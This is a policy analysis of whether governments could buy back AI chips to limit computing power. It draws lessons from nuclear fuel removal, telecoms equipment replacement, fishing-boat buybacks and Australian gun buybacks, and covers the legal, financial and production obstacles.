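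As reactor fuel, 440.9 kg at this enrichment would be worth about $7 million at the 1994 prices. The $300 billion plan was part of a settlement for a whole war, so it isn't a price for the uranium. But the gap between the two figures suggests that the uranium's value as fuel matters little once a government treats its stock as a source of security or bargaining power. A government that saw its AI chips the same way might not sell them at any price per chip.

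### Universities and companies with HEU

Private and academic holders had less room to refuse, because many of them never fully owned their uranium. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed only the federal government to own such material, until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964. The Department of Energy still generally keeps title to the fuel in university reactors and takes it back after use. In the European Union, the European Atomic Energy Community owns civilian fissile material under Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty, and reactor operators have a right to use it.

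Governments also had power over these holders through licences. In 1986 the American nuclear regulator adopted a rule requiring research reactors to convert to LEU if a suitable fuel existed and the federal government paid for the change. An operator that couldn't get the fuel or the money could keep using HEU, which is why the reactors at MIT and the University of Missouri still run on it.

Governments kept no comparable title to AI chips. They let companies sell the chips like any other equipment, and the buyers have since divided up the rights in ways that make a sale harder to arrange.

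### Who owns a cluster of AI chips?

Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count, but Epoch doesn't use strict legal or financial criteria to assign ownership. Some of the computing power it credits to a technology company may partly belong to a data center developer or outside investors, often through a joint venture or a company set up for the purpose. Epoch cites some of xAI's data centers as an example and expects the same of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Even a company that owns its chips outright may have pledged them as security for a loan.

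Leasing separates the owner from the user more completely. *AI chip financing*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a $500 billion arrangement between Nvidia and investment firms including Apollo, KKR and BlackRock. A finance vehicle buys chips from Nvidia and leases them to a technology company, whose rent repays the vehicle's debts. The investors are expected to divide that debt by risk, with junior lenders taking losses before senior ones in return for higher interest. Nvidia guarantees that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value during the lease, and covers the first losses if they don't.

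The company that runs the chips may then rent them to another company. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and provides it to its own customers. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents capacity to Anthropic and to Google, even though Google owns more AI chips than any other company in the world.

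The table shows how a voluntary sale would typically affect each party. It follows the general rules of American commercial law, under which a buyer usually takes goods subject to existing leases and registered loans. Individual contracts can change these effects.

| Party | What it has | Must it agree? | What a sale could disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner, sometimes a finance vehicle | Title to the chips | Yes | Its promises to lenders and lessees |
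| Lender | A claim on the chips until the borrower repays | Yes, unless the sale clears the debt | Interest and security for the loan |
| Landlord | The building and its power supply | Usually not | Future rent from the site |
| Cloud operator that leases the chips | The right to use them for a fixed term | Yes, if the buyer wants them before the lease ends | Contracts with its customers |
| AI developer | A contract for computing capacity | Usually not | Training runs and products |

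A fair price for the chips may not be enough to secure a sale. In an invented example, a finance vehicle buys chips for $100 million, mostly with borrowed money, and leases them to a cloud company. Nvidia guarantees that the chips will be worth at least $25 million. Two years later the vehicle still owes $50 million, and similar chips sell for $45 million. If the government offers $45 million, the lenders lose $5 million and the vehicle's investors get nothing, so both would rather keep collecting rent. Nvidia doesn't have to cover the shortfall, because the chips are still worth more than it guaranteed. The cloud company would lose the use of the chips and have to compensate its customers, but it would get no share of the sale price.

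To get everyone to agree, the government would have to pay off the loan, buy out the lease and probably cover the cloud company's broken contracts. It would also have to identify all these parties. Pinsent Masons points out that leasing already makes it unclear whether the owner or the user is responsible for complying with export controls, and how those controls apply when the owner leases the chips to someone new.

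A large owner that agreed to sell could also choose which uses of its chips to give up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that much of Google's computing power is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it out or uses it elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1 million to 2.5 million). Google owned about 5 million in all. If a government bought a third of Google's chips to slow the development of more powerful models, Google could hand over chips used to recommend videos and leave DeepMind's alone.

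The same problem arises with a developer that rents its chips. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving its users, who number about a billion. A government could buy from Microsoft the chips that OpenAI rents, but OpenAI would decide whether to cut research or its service, and it could look for another cloud company to replace the lost computing power.

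### Compulsory purchase

If an owner refuses to sell, a government can try to take the chips and pay for them. The US Fifth Amendment lets the federal government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about growers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court confirmed that the compensation requirement covers movable goods as well as land. Courts read "public use" broadly, so preventing a dangerous AI project would probably qualify.

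The president would still need authority from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. The Defense Production Act of 1950 once included a general power to requisition goods for national defence, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The act's remaining powers mainly let the government put its own orders first and allocate scarce materials. The government might argue that allocation covers chips already in a data center, but no court is known to have tested that argument. A buyback on any scale would be much safer legally with a new law.

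Just compensation normally means market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. To determine it, the court would have to settle questions about future rents that investors and cloud companies already disagree on. It would also have to choose a valuation date, which could greatly affect the amount owed. On the earlier illustrative estimate, rising rents added more than $200 billion to the value of 15 million H100-equivalents between October 2025 and March 2026.

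Compulsory purchase would remove the need for everyone's consent, but some of those affected would not be compensated. Lenders have a reasonable claim to a share of the payment. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took over unfinished navy boats, which left the builder's suppliers unable to enforce their claims on the boats. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for those claims.

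An AI developer that only rents chips would be in a weaker position. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for a year, and Omnia Commercial Co. lost the benefit of a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. On that reasoning, the government could requisition Microsoft's chips, pay Microsoft and its lenders, and pay nothing to OpenAI. OpenAI's best hope of compensation might be its contract with Microsoft, but that contract could well excuse Microsoft when the government seizes the equipment.

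### Regulation without purchase

A government could also leave the chips where they are and restrict how owners use them. In deciding whether the owner of restricted property is due compensation, American courts usually weigh how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets reasonable expectations about the investment, and the kind of government action involved. They rarely order compensation when the property keeps most of its value. A limit on very large training runs, or a duty to register chips and admit inspectors, would therefore probably cost the government little beyond inspectors' wages.

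It is harder to predict whether an order to switch chips off permanently would require compensation. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule destroying all the economic value of land normally does. It added that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make their property worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. Most of the money chips earn comes from running them, so that remark may not cover them.

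An order to surrender or destroy chips would be riskier still for a government that didn't want to pay. The closest recent precedent is the federal rule that made owners give up or destroy bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster. A federal appeals court rejected owners' claims for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), largely because an older law already banned machine guns and the agency had authority to interpret it. The Supreme Court later struck down the rule. A government could not rely on an older ban for AI chips, because none exists, and *Horne* would support a compensation claim from an owner who had to hand them over.

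### Foreign owners and investment treaties

Foreign companies with chips in the United States can also claim compensation under the Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), after the government requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for ships under construction. During an armed conflict, however, a 2001 amendment to American sanctions law lets the president confiscate the property of foreigners who took part in attacks on the country.

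Investment treaties also protect many owners of data centers abroad. Under a typical treaty, a government may take a foreign investor's property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment, and the investor can bring a claim before an international tribunal. The United States has no such treaty with the United Arab Emirates, and its talks with China never produced one. A company may still be covered if it invested through a subsidiary in a country that has a suitable treaty.

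These treaties often make exceptions for security. The American model treaty of 2012 lets each government take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which leaves a tribunal little to review. Older treaties can give governments less freedom. In *CC/Devas v. India*, a tribunal ruled in 2016 on India's cancellation of a deal for satellite radio frequencies. It accepted the security argument for the 60% of the frequencies that India had set aside for military and similar needs, and held India liable for taking the rest. If a government seized every chip in a data center because some were dangerous, a tribunal might similarly excuse only part of the seizure. No tribunal is known to have decided a case about AI chips.

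### Armies, state funds and smugglers

Some holders would ignore both an offer and a court order. The nuclear removal program has worked mostly with civilian sites, and Russia's 500 tonnes of warhead uranium came from weapons it had already chosen to dismantle. An American president can order the armed forces to give up their chips, but a foreign army will do so only if its government agrees. That government may also be unwilling to reveal how many chips the army has.

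Outsiders would find it harder to predict whether state-backed funds would sell. MGX, a fund linked to the government of Abu Dhabi, was among the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. Such a fund may want a financial return and sell like any other investor, or it may hold chips because its government wants a domestic AI industry. Epoch AI's figures for China don't resolve this uncertainty, because they group chips by where the buyer is based and don't separate state-owned companies from private ones.

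Owners of smuggled chips have a different problem, since offering to sell them would mean admitting to a crime. A person who wilfully breaks American export controls faces up to 20 years in prison. If the authorities can find the chips and prove the offence, they can often confiscate them without paying. A buyback is therefore useful mainly for chips the authorities can't find, but the owners of those chips have the most reason to stay hidden.

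Compulsory registration would run into the same difficulty. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish a man for failing to register an illegal firearm, because registering it would have incriminated him. Congress solved this by barring prosecutors from using registration details as evidence of earlier offences, and the Court accepted the amended law in 1971. A chip register could include the same protection. Companies have no right against self-incrimination in American law, so the protection would matter mostly for individual dealers and small owners.

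American promises would do little to reassure a buyer in China, who may have broken US law without ever entering the United States. That buyer would worry more about the Chinese authorities and about exposing their supplier. Beijing would have to make the offer itself and protect those who accepted it. Paying the market price could also reward smuggling, so an amnesty with little or no money might be more sensible.

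### Would five companies be easier than dozens of states?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so one act of Congress could bind them all. Washington and Beijing together have authority over the owners of about three-quarters of it, including the chips that Chinese companies hold openly. The uranium removal program had to persuade governments one at a time, and each could refuse. The Soviet Union alone had supplied reactors fuelled with highly enriched uranium to at least seventeen countries.

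Those owners also depend on their governments for building permits, electricity connections and public contracts. Washington could offer these as part of the compensation, much as it gave Ukraine a neutron source. Directors have to justify a sale to their shareholders, but they are unlikely to call their chips a national treasure, as Lukashenko did with Belarus's nuclear material.

Concentrated ownership of the chips has drawbacks for the buyer. The removal program usually dealt with institutes that were short of money and barely used their uranium. The hyperscalers are far richer and could afford years of litigation. Several also run data centers abroad, where the host government might object to losing the chips or claim them for itself.

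The harder negotiation would probably be between the two governments. Neither is likely to make its companies sell unless the other does the same, and each would have to accept the other's count of the chips that were left. The talks over Iran's uranium also depend mainly on two governments, and concern less than half a tonne of material that everyone agrees is dangerous. They have not produced a deal, despite a signed memorandum and months of mediation.

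## Would a buyback leave fewer chips in use?

Even if Washington and Beijing reached a deal and their companies sold their chips, factories would still be making new chips, and the number in use would stay down only until those replaced the ones sold. The nuclear programs have rarely had this problem, because hardly anyone sends fresh highly enriched uranium (HEU) to a site that has just removed it.

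### Why cleared reactors stay cleared

Leaving aside wear and decay, the sum is the same for uranium and for chips:

stock next year = stock this year − removals + new deliveries.

Most civilian reactors that have given up HEU receive no new deliveries of it. The main suppliers have restricted exports. Since 1992, American law has allowed HEU exports for a research reactor only if no suitable low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel exists and the operator has agreed to switch once it does. Reactors that have converted to LEU also no longer need HEU. An operator who wanted it anyway would have to find a government willing to supply it.

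Suppliers can make exceptions to this policy of restraint. In late 2022, Russia shipped China tonnes of uranium enriched to about 30% as fuel for a new fast reactor. The removal program had no power over that sale. But suppliers have kept to the policy at the small research sites where most removals take place, and nobody expects them to send new HEU to Caracas, for example.

New deliveries are the largest factor in how many AI chips are in use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so factories added twice as much that year as existed at the start.

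### How quickly would production refill the gap?

The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles every seven months.

More recent growth has been slower. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was roughly sixfold a year. Some signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

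The nine-month doubling time is for new sales, but if sales grow steadily, the total soon grows at nearly the same rate. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts one year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times, a doubling time of just under nine months.

These rates make it possible to estimate how long a buyback's effect would last. Let *S* be the stock on the day of the buyback, *f* the share of it that the government buys and destroys, and *T* the doubling time. If the factories carry on as they would have done anyway, then after *t* months they will have made

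*S* × 2^(*t*/*T*) − *S*

of new capacity. The gap closes when this equals the amount destroyed, *f* × *S*. Dividing both sides by *S* gives 2^(*t*/*T*) = 1 + *f*, and therefore

*t* = *T* × log₂(1 + *f*).

If the stock doubles every seven months, factories replace a tenth of it in about one month and half of it in about four. The table compares this with the newer rate. In the last column, production stays constant at its average for 2025, when factories made two-thirds of the capacity that existed at the end of the year.

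| Share destroyed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | No growth in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 month | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 25% | 2.3 months | 2.9 months | 4.5 months |
| 50% | 4.1 months | 5.3 months | 9 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 9 months | 18 months |

Even in the last column, the world would need only a year and a half to replace every AI chip it had. A single supplier can replace a large number of chips quickly. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a tenth of the stock that Epoch counted in the spring.

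The formula applies only if the government destroys the chips and the buyback doesn't affect production. The second condition is a reasonable assumption for the first few months, because a factory's output depends on its machines and not on how many chips its customers already own. Over several years, higher prices might lead companies to build more factories, or the fear of another buyback might discourage investors.

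New chips would take longer to replace those bought back, because some would only replace worn-out ones. But according to Epoch AI, two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock, so few chips are old enough for this to matter much yet.

The formula also measures computing capacity, not the number of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% in that third quarter, but the combined capacity of the chips shipped doubled because the newer ones are more powerful. The number of chips in use could therefore stay below its pre-buyback level for some time after capacity had recovered. That would make inspectors' work a little easier but would not limit training.

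A government could fairly object that the world would have had even more chips without the buyback. Suppose capacity would otherwise double every nine months. If the government destroyed half the stock and production did not change, the world would have 5.8 times its original capacity two years later instead of 6.3 times, or 8% less. The buyback would delay growth by about a month and cost at least $125 billion on the earlier estimates.

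Better training methods would shorten the effect further. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the lowest of the earlier estimates, and production grew 2.5 times a year, the world would regain the capability lost with that half in about three months.

### What would sellers do with the money?

An owner that sells its chips then has cash and a building with unused power connections, which is much of what it needs to install newer chips.

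Whether a seller can use the money to buy more computing power than it gave up depends on the price per unit of computing. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that chips of that generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At $40,000, a B200 costs $16,000 per H100-equivalent. All four illustrative prices for a used H100 in the earlier table, from $16,600 to $34,400, are higher.

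For example, a company that sold 1,000 H100s at $29,000 each would receive $29 million, enough to buy 725 B200s. These would have the capacity of about 1,800 H100s, so the government would have paid for an 80% upgrade. The new chips would draw about 725 kilowatts, compared with 700 for the old ones, so they would nearly fit the same power supply. The real gain would be smaller, because the company would also need new servers and networking, and the shortage may have pushed B200 prices above Huang's range.

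The shortage also limits how much the seller's replacement purchases add to the world total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand was still outstripping supply in November 2026. While that lasts, any B200s the seller buys would otherwise have gone to another buyer. The payment mostly affects who gets the new chips, and adds few to the total until manufacturers have had time to expand. If a government wants to reduce computing worldwide, replacement purchases therefore undo no more of the reduction than the formula already allows for, at least at first, but they could undo all of it if the aim is to reduce one particular company's computing.

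A buyback agreement could make the seller promise not to buy more chips, but the seller could then rent them, and the rented chips could be anywhere. At November's rate of $3.11 an hour, $29 million would rent 1,000 H100s around the clock for almost thirteen months. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power, but notes that this excludes whatever they rent from data centers abroad.

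Renting makes a buyback in a single country especially ineffective. Epoch AI estimates, based on customs records, that about 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made for itself. If only China bought back chips, the former owners could look for replacements to rent among the other 90%. An American program would reach far more of the stock, but American companies already rent and build data centers overseas and would have a strong incentive to do more of it.

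### Controlling new chips first

Supporters of limits on AI can answer most of this by arguing that no sensible government would buy old chips while letting anyone purchase new ones. In the regime that Barnett describes, based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would track chip production closely enough to ensure that only monitored data centers received new chips. The total number of chips could keep growing, but the buyback only has to reduce the number outside those data centers, and new chips would no longer add to that number.

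Barnett considers new chip production much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold, because so few factories and suppliers are involved. He thinks a new manufacturing method that doesn't need today's enormous factories is possible but unlikely in the near term. He also warns that once AI hardware has spread widely, governments may not be able to reverse the spread.

How well such a regime would work depends on how many new chips escape it. Suppose a government recovered all 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. If the world's stock of 20 million grew to 2.6 times its size over the next year, factories would add 32 million. If 2% of those escaped, that would be 640,000 chips, and the hidden stock would be back to about its old size within a year or so. If only 0.2% escaped and output then held steady, it would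 take about ten years.

Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's computing power under the export controls in force up to 2025. Controls would therefore have to be more than ten times tighter than those to get the second result. That is possible, because the export controls covered sales to only a few countries, whereas this regime would approve the destination of every chip. But if a government started paying for hidden chips before it had such controls, the same dealers could restock and the money would be wasted.

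With those controls in place, paying small owners is much more promising than you would expect from the refill formula. Each cluster that moves into a monitored building is one less place where somebody could train a model in secret. Experience with other programs suggests that replacement is the right thing to worry about. Governments have often paid private owners to give up equipment they were using, and the results have depended heavily on what the owners could get next.

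### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Congress passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 to clear American networks of equipment that the government considers a security risk, chiefly from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Under a program known in the industry as "rip and replace", the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, reimburses carriers for the reasonable cost of removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. Reviewers compare every invoice with the FCC's published catalogue of expected prices.

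The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the program's approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion, but Congress initially provided only $1.9 billion. For several years the FCC could promise small carriers only about 40% of their costs, so many couldn't finish the work and some couldn't start it. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with proceeds from a radio spectrum auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

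Work sped up once the money arrived. By June 2026, carriers had certified that they had finished 53 of the 126 projects in the main group, companies with up to two million customers. Six months earlier they had certified 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). By the end of May, the FCC had received 57,743 claims and approved $1.49 billion in payments. Most carriers that had not finished by the May deadline got extensions. The FCC had first turned down applications from Level 3, a larger company, for lack of funds. It later allotted Level 3 just under 30% of its estimated costs, and the company has until May 2027 to finish.

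Besides money problems, about 35% of carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment in the latest round of reports, twice the share of six months before. They described long waits, higher prices and competition from other buyers. About 15% were short of workers, 15% had lost time to bad weather, and 11% had problems with permits or access to leased sites. An owner replacing AI chips in the 2026 shortage could expect at least similar trouble getting replacements.

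Even with invoices, site inspections and quarterly reports, the FCC has had trouble confirming what happened to some of the old equipment. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused inspectors access to two sites. Later that year a broadband provider in Utah admitted it couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment, and paid $11,000 to settle, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. A pallet of missing H100s would be worth millions, while a used Huawei radio is worth little to anyone in America, so a chip program would need stronger inspections and much larger fines.

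The FCC has also worked to stop the same equipment from coming back. It was already blocking new Huawei and ZTE models, and in June 2026 it moved to extend its import ban to older ones (Deng 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*). A carrier that has removed a Huawei radio can't easily buy another.

This program resembles a chip buyback more closely than nuclear removal does in one respect, because the owners were private companies that used the equipment every day to serve paying customers. The government therefore had to pay for a working replacement as well as for the removal. But the government wanted the equipment removed because of who had made it. A carrier that replaces a Huawei radio with one from Nokia or Ericsson has as much network capacity as before, and that counts as a success under the program. If a government paid for AI chips on the same terms, the owner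 would also have as much computing power as before, so the total would not fall. The design would suit an exchange of ordinary chips for ones with built-in monitoring, if anybody made them.

### Fishing boats that came back

Fishing-vessel buybacks do aim to reduce the total number of boats. When a fishery has too many boats for its fish, a government can pay some owners to leave. But *Buybacks in Fisheries*, from the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, explains that the remaining boats can then catch more, and fewer owners share the profits. Those profits give the owners both a reason and the money to buy bigger engines and better fish-finding equipment, and also attract new boats to the fishery.

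Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005), in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries*, start from the complaint that most buybacks fail because capacity gradually returns in this way. In British Columbia's salmon fishery, for example, Canada bought out boats or licences in 1970, 1981, 1993, 1996 and from 1998 to 2000. In the late 1990s, after four rounds, economists still found that catching the salmon cost more than the fish were worth.

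Clark and colleagues also show that buybacks generally do harm once owners expect them. In a later paper, *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark, Munro and colleagues find that even tradable catch quotas can't be relied on to solve this problem fully.

Capping the number of boats doesn't necessarily limit fishing capacity either. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* says a buyback may work where nobody can replace the boats or licences it removes. But it warns of "capital stuffing", in which owners make the remaining boats larger or more efficient until they can catch as much as the old fleet. Similarly, if the number of chips were capped, owners would replace H100s with more powerful B200s.

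The most encouraging case is the groundfish fishery on the US Pacific coast, which the government declared a disaster in 2000. In 2003 the government held a reverse auction, in which boat owners stated the price at which they would leave the fishery. Officials ranked the bids by each boat's past fishing earnings per dollar asked, then accepted them in order until the $46 million budget ran out. They bought 91 of the 108 boats offered, at an average of about $505,000 each. Those boats had brought in 40% of the trawl fleet's revenue the year before.

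In *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*, Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) used records from 1994 to 2010 to compare ports that had lost many boats with ports that had lost few. For each percentage point of capacity that left a port, the revenue of its remaining boats rose by 1.4% on average. Over seven years, the remaining owners gained about $24 million after running costs and fees. The gains persisted, which suggests that competition from new capacity had not yet eliminated them, though the study measured the owners' revenue and not the fleet's catching power.

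Several rules protected the result. Since 1994, boats had needed one of a limited number of permits to work in the fishery, and the buyback retired each boat's permit along with the boat. The boats could never fish commercially again, in any fishery. Managers also announced that future catch quotas would depend on catches up to 2003, so nobody could earn a larger quota by expanding afterwards. Strabo and colleagues consider these rules an important reason the gains lasted, and they don't claim that a buyback would do as well without them.

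Sellers in the Oregon ports of Astoria and Newport still put some of the money back into fishing, buying other boats, unused permits and more crab pots. The permits brought idle fishing capacity back into use, and the crab pots moved fishing pressure to another fishery. A company that sold its chips and rented computing power abroad would be doing much the same.

The Pacific program also suggests a way to pay for a chip buyback. Only $10 million of its budget was public money. The other $36 million was a loan, which the remaining owners are repaying over thirty years through a fee on their catch. They approved the plan with 85% of the vote, and in the first seven years they gained an average of $4.66 for each dollar of fees. Removing AI chips during a shortage would also raise rents for every owner who kept theirs, and a government could recover some of that through a levy. However, boats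 in ports that had lost almost no capacity gained almost nothing and paid the same rate, so a levy on all chip owners might meet more resistance than the average gain would suggest.

Like chips, fishing boats are productive equipment that private owners keep improving, and a buyback makes the remaining ones more profitable. But a fleet's catching power typically grows by a few percent a year, while AI computing capacity grows by about 150%. Fishing authorities also had a fixed number of permits, whereas anyone may run an AI chip without one.

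### Australia's gun buybacks

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks the Australian government and the states agreed to ban pump-action shotguns and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and to require a licence and registration for every gun. Owners had about a year to hand in the banned guns for payment. They surrendered about 640,000, commonly estimated at a fifth or more of all guns in the country, and received roughly A$300 million. The government raised the money by temporarily increasing the levy that helps fund public health insurance.

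The total later rose again, and by December 2025 Australians owned more than 4 million guns, more than at the time of the Port Arthur massacre, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*. The population had grown by about half, so the number of guns per person did not necessarily rise. But licensed owners kept buying the types of gun that were still legal.

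The lasting change was in the kinds of guns people could own. The government had banned both importing and possessing certain types, so a farmer who gave up a semi-automatic rifle could use the payment to buy a bolt-action one but not another semi-automatic. The Australia Today's *Albanese government announces national gun buyback scheme after Bondi terror attack* describes the 1996 buyback as part of an agreement on nationwide standards. Without that agreement, owners could have spent the payments on more of the same guns. Mass shootings became much rarer afterwards. Other gun deaths also fell, but they had already been falling, so researchers disagree about how much of that fall was due to the new laws. A smaller buyback in 2003 collected almost 70,000 handguns.

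After a father and son killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Australia's federal government proposed a new national buyback. New South Wales started collecting guns on 2 November 2026. The state has limited how many guns a licence holder may own and moved some types into stricter categories. The Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway* estimates that these changes affect about 50,000 owners and up to 274,000 guns, about 24% of those registered in the state. The state and federal governments are splitting the compensation equally.

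Owners handed in 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to surrender another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these are about 4% of the guns affected. One month is too short to judge the scheme, especially as payments for the most valuable guns don't begin until 2027.

The guns handed in first may not be the ones that matter most. Perez (2026), in *None of them*, reported that the state's police minister said she believed none of the guns surrendered so far would have been used in crime. That fits what one would expect when people choose what to give up. The effort isn't pointless, though, since the older of the Bondi attackers had a licence and owned his guns legally.

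The price list encourages the same choice. The scheme currently pays a fixed amount for each type of gun, from A$450 for an air rifle to A$1,000 for a revolver or centrefire rifle, whatever the gun is worth. An owner who is three guns over the limit will naturally hand in the three worth least. A government that offered one price for every H100 would attract the chips with the most faults and the least working life left. It would have to test each chip before paying, or accept that it was buying chips close to scrap.

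The gun programs are the best match for the small holders whom a chip buyback would find hardest to reach. They dealt with tens or hundreds of thousands of private owners, many with only a few guns, and with some guns that were on no official record. The limit on guns per licence also resembles the draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, and it stops an owner at the limit from replacing what they sold. But in 2026 the state already had a register that police could use to identify who held more than the limit. Gun laws can also ban a mechanism that any inspector can see, which isn't possible with chips, and few gun owners earn their living from the guns they give up.

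Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined Australia's new scheme. The other states and territories have either set up their own programs or refused. The New Daily (2026) reports that the rural-based Nationals have also introduced a repeal bill in the federal Senate. When the government announced the scheme in 2025, it warned that "gun laws are only as strong as the weakest state". This weakness would be worse for chips, because someone has to carry a gun across a state border to use it on the other side, while a company whose country has bought up its chips could rent others abroad the same day.

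## Which features of the nuclear programs still work for chips?

A chip buyback might borrow seven features of nuclear removal. Two carry over almost unchanged, three need altering, and two fail. One of the seven is the suppliers' continuing rights, which they wrote into their uranium export agreements long before any removal. In the telecoms, fishing and gun programs, by contrast, the rules on what owners could buy next came with the buyback.

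| Nuclear feature | Verdict for chips | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier keeps rights over what it exported | Works if altered | Today's rules govern where a chip goes next, but don't make its owner give it back |
| Replacement before removal | Works if altered | A new chip in the owner's hands undoes the purchase, while access to a monitored one doesn't |
| Most dangerous stock first | Works if altered | Inspectors should start with the largest clusters, but money does most good among small ones |
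| The buyer pays for transport and disposal | Works | Moving servers is cheap, though it won't persuade an owner whose chips earn money |
| Conversion to a less dangerous form | Fails for now | No refit leaves a chip good for ordinary work and useless for a forbidden training run |
| Gathering material at a few guarded sites | Works | Data centers already do this, but whoever controls the site can seize everything in it |
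| Declaring a country cleared | Fails | No register shows how many chips there were to begin with |

### Consent rights over uranium

The United States can't export a reactor or its fuel until it has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the receiving country. This is called a 123 agreement, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs it. Since 1978, that section has listed terms the partner must accept. The partner may not transfer American material to another country, reprocess it or enrich it further without American consent. It may store highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium only where the United States has approved in advance. Safeguards on the material continue for as long as the partner controls it, even if the agreement ends.

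Each consent has its own procedure. Before a reactor operator can send American fuel to a plant in a third country, the Department of Energy has to find that the shipment won't harm American security, get the State Department's agreement, and then publish a notice and wait at least 15 days. Some partners have negotiated consent in advance, as Japan did for reprocessing in its 1988 agreement. The terms also cover what a partner makes with American exports, including the plutonium that forms in American fuel.

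The strongest clause lets the United States demand its material back, but only if a partner without recognized nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or breaks off its inspection agreement with the IAEA. Even then, under the American agreement with India, signed in 2008, a government that takes material back has to pay the material's fair market value and the costs of removal, so using the right can amount to something very like a compulsory purchase.

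The United States isn't known to have forced a return in this way. The removals described so far went ahead by agreement, and consent rights helped mainly by limiting what else the holder could do with the fuel. An institute that can't sell, reprocess or move its fuel without American approval has few better options than sending it to the United States. But the rights don't extend to other countries' exports, and most of the fuel left in Caracas was British.

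These rights are also no substitute for knowing where the material is. GAO reported in 2011 that when Congress asked for an accounting in 1992, American agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg of American HEU abroad. Governments can also disagree about whether the rights still apply, as the United States and India did after the agreement covering India's Tarapur reactors expired in 1993 and they disputed whether India still needed American consent to reprocess the spent fuel.

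### What a chip exporter keeps

Export licences give the US government some of the same powers over chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) loosened the rules for exports to China and Macau. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department. Its default had been to refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, but it now decides case by case if the exporter certifies that a list of conditions is met.

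Several conditions are meant to protect American supply. For example, the computing capacity a company sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for the same product. Others resemble consent clauses. The chips may not go to military users, and the exporter must name any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and have an independent American laboratory test a sample from each shipment.

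The closest parallel to nuclear trade is the restriction on what the chips produce. A cloud company that receives the chips needs the bureau's agreement before giving model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application. Nuclear trade rules restrict transfers of plutonium in the same way. Unlike plutonium, which leaves a country in a shielded cask, model weights can leave over the internet.

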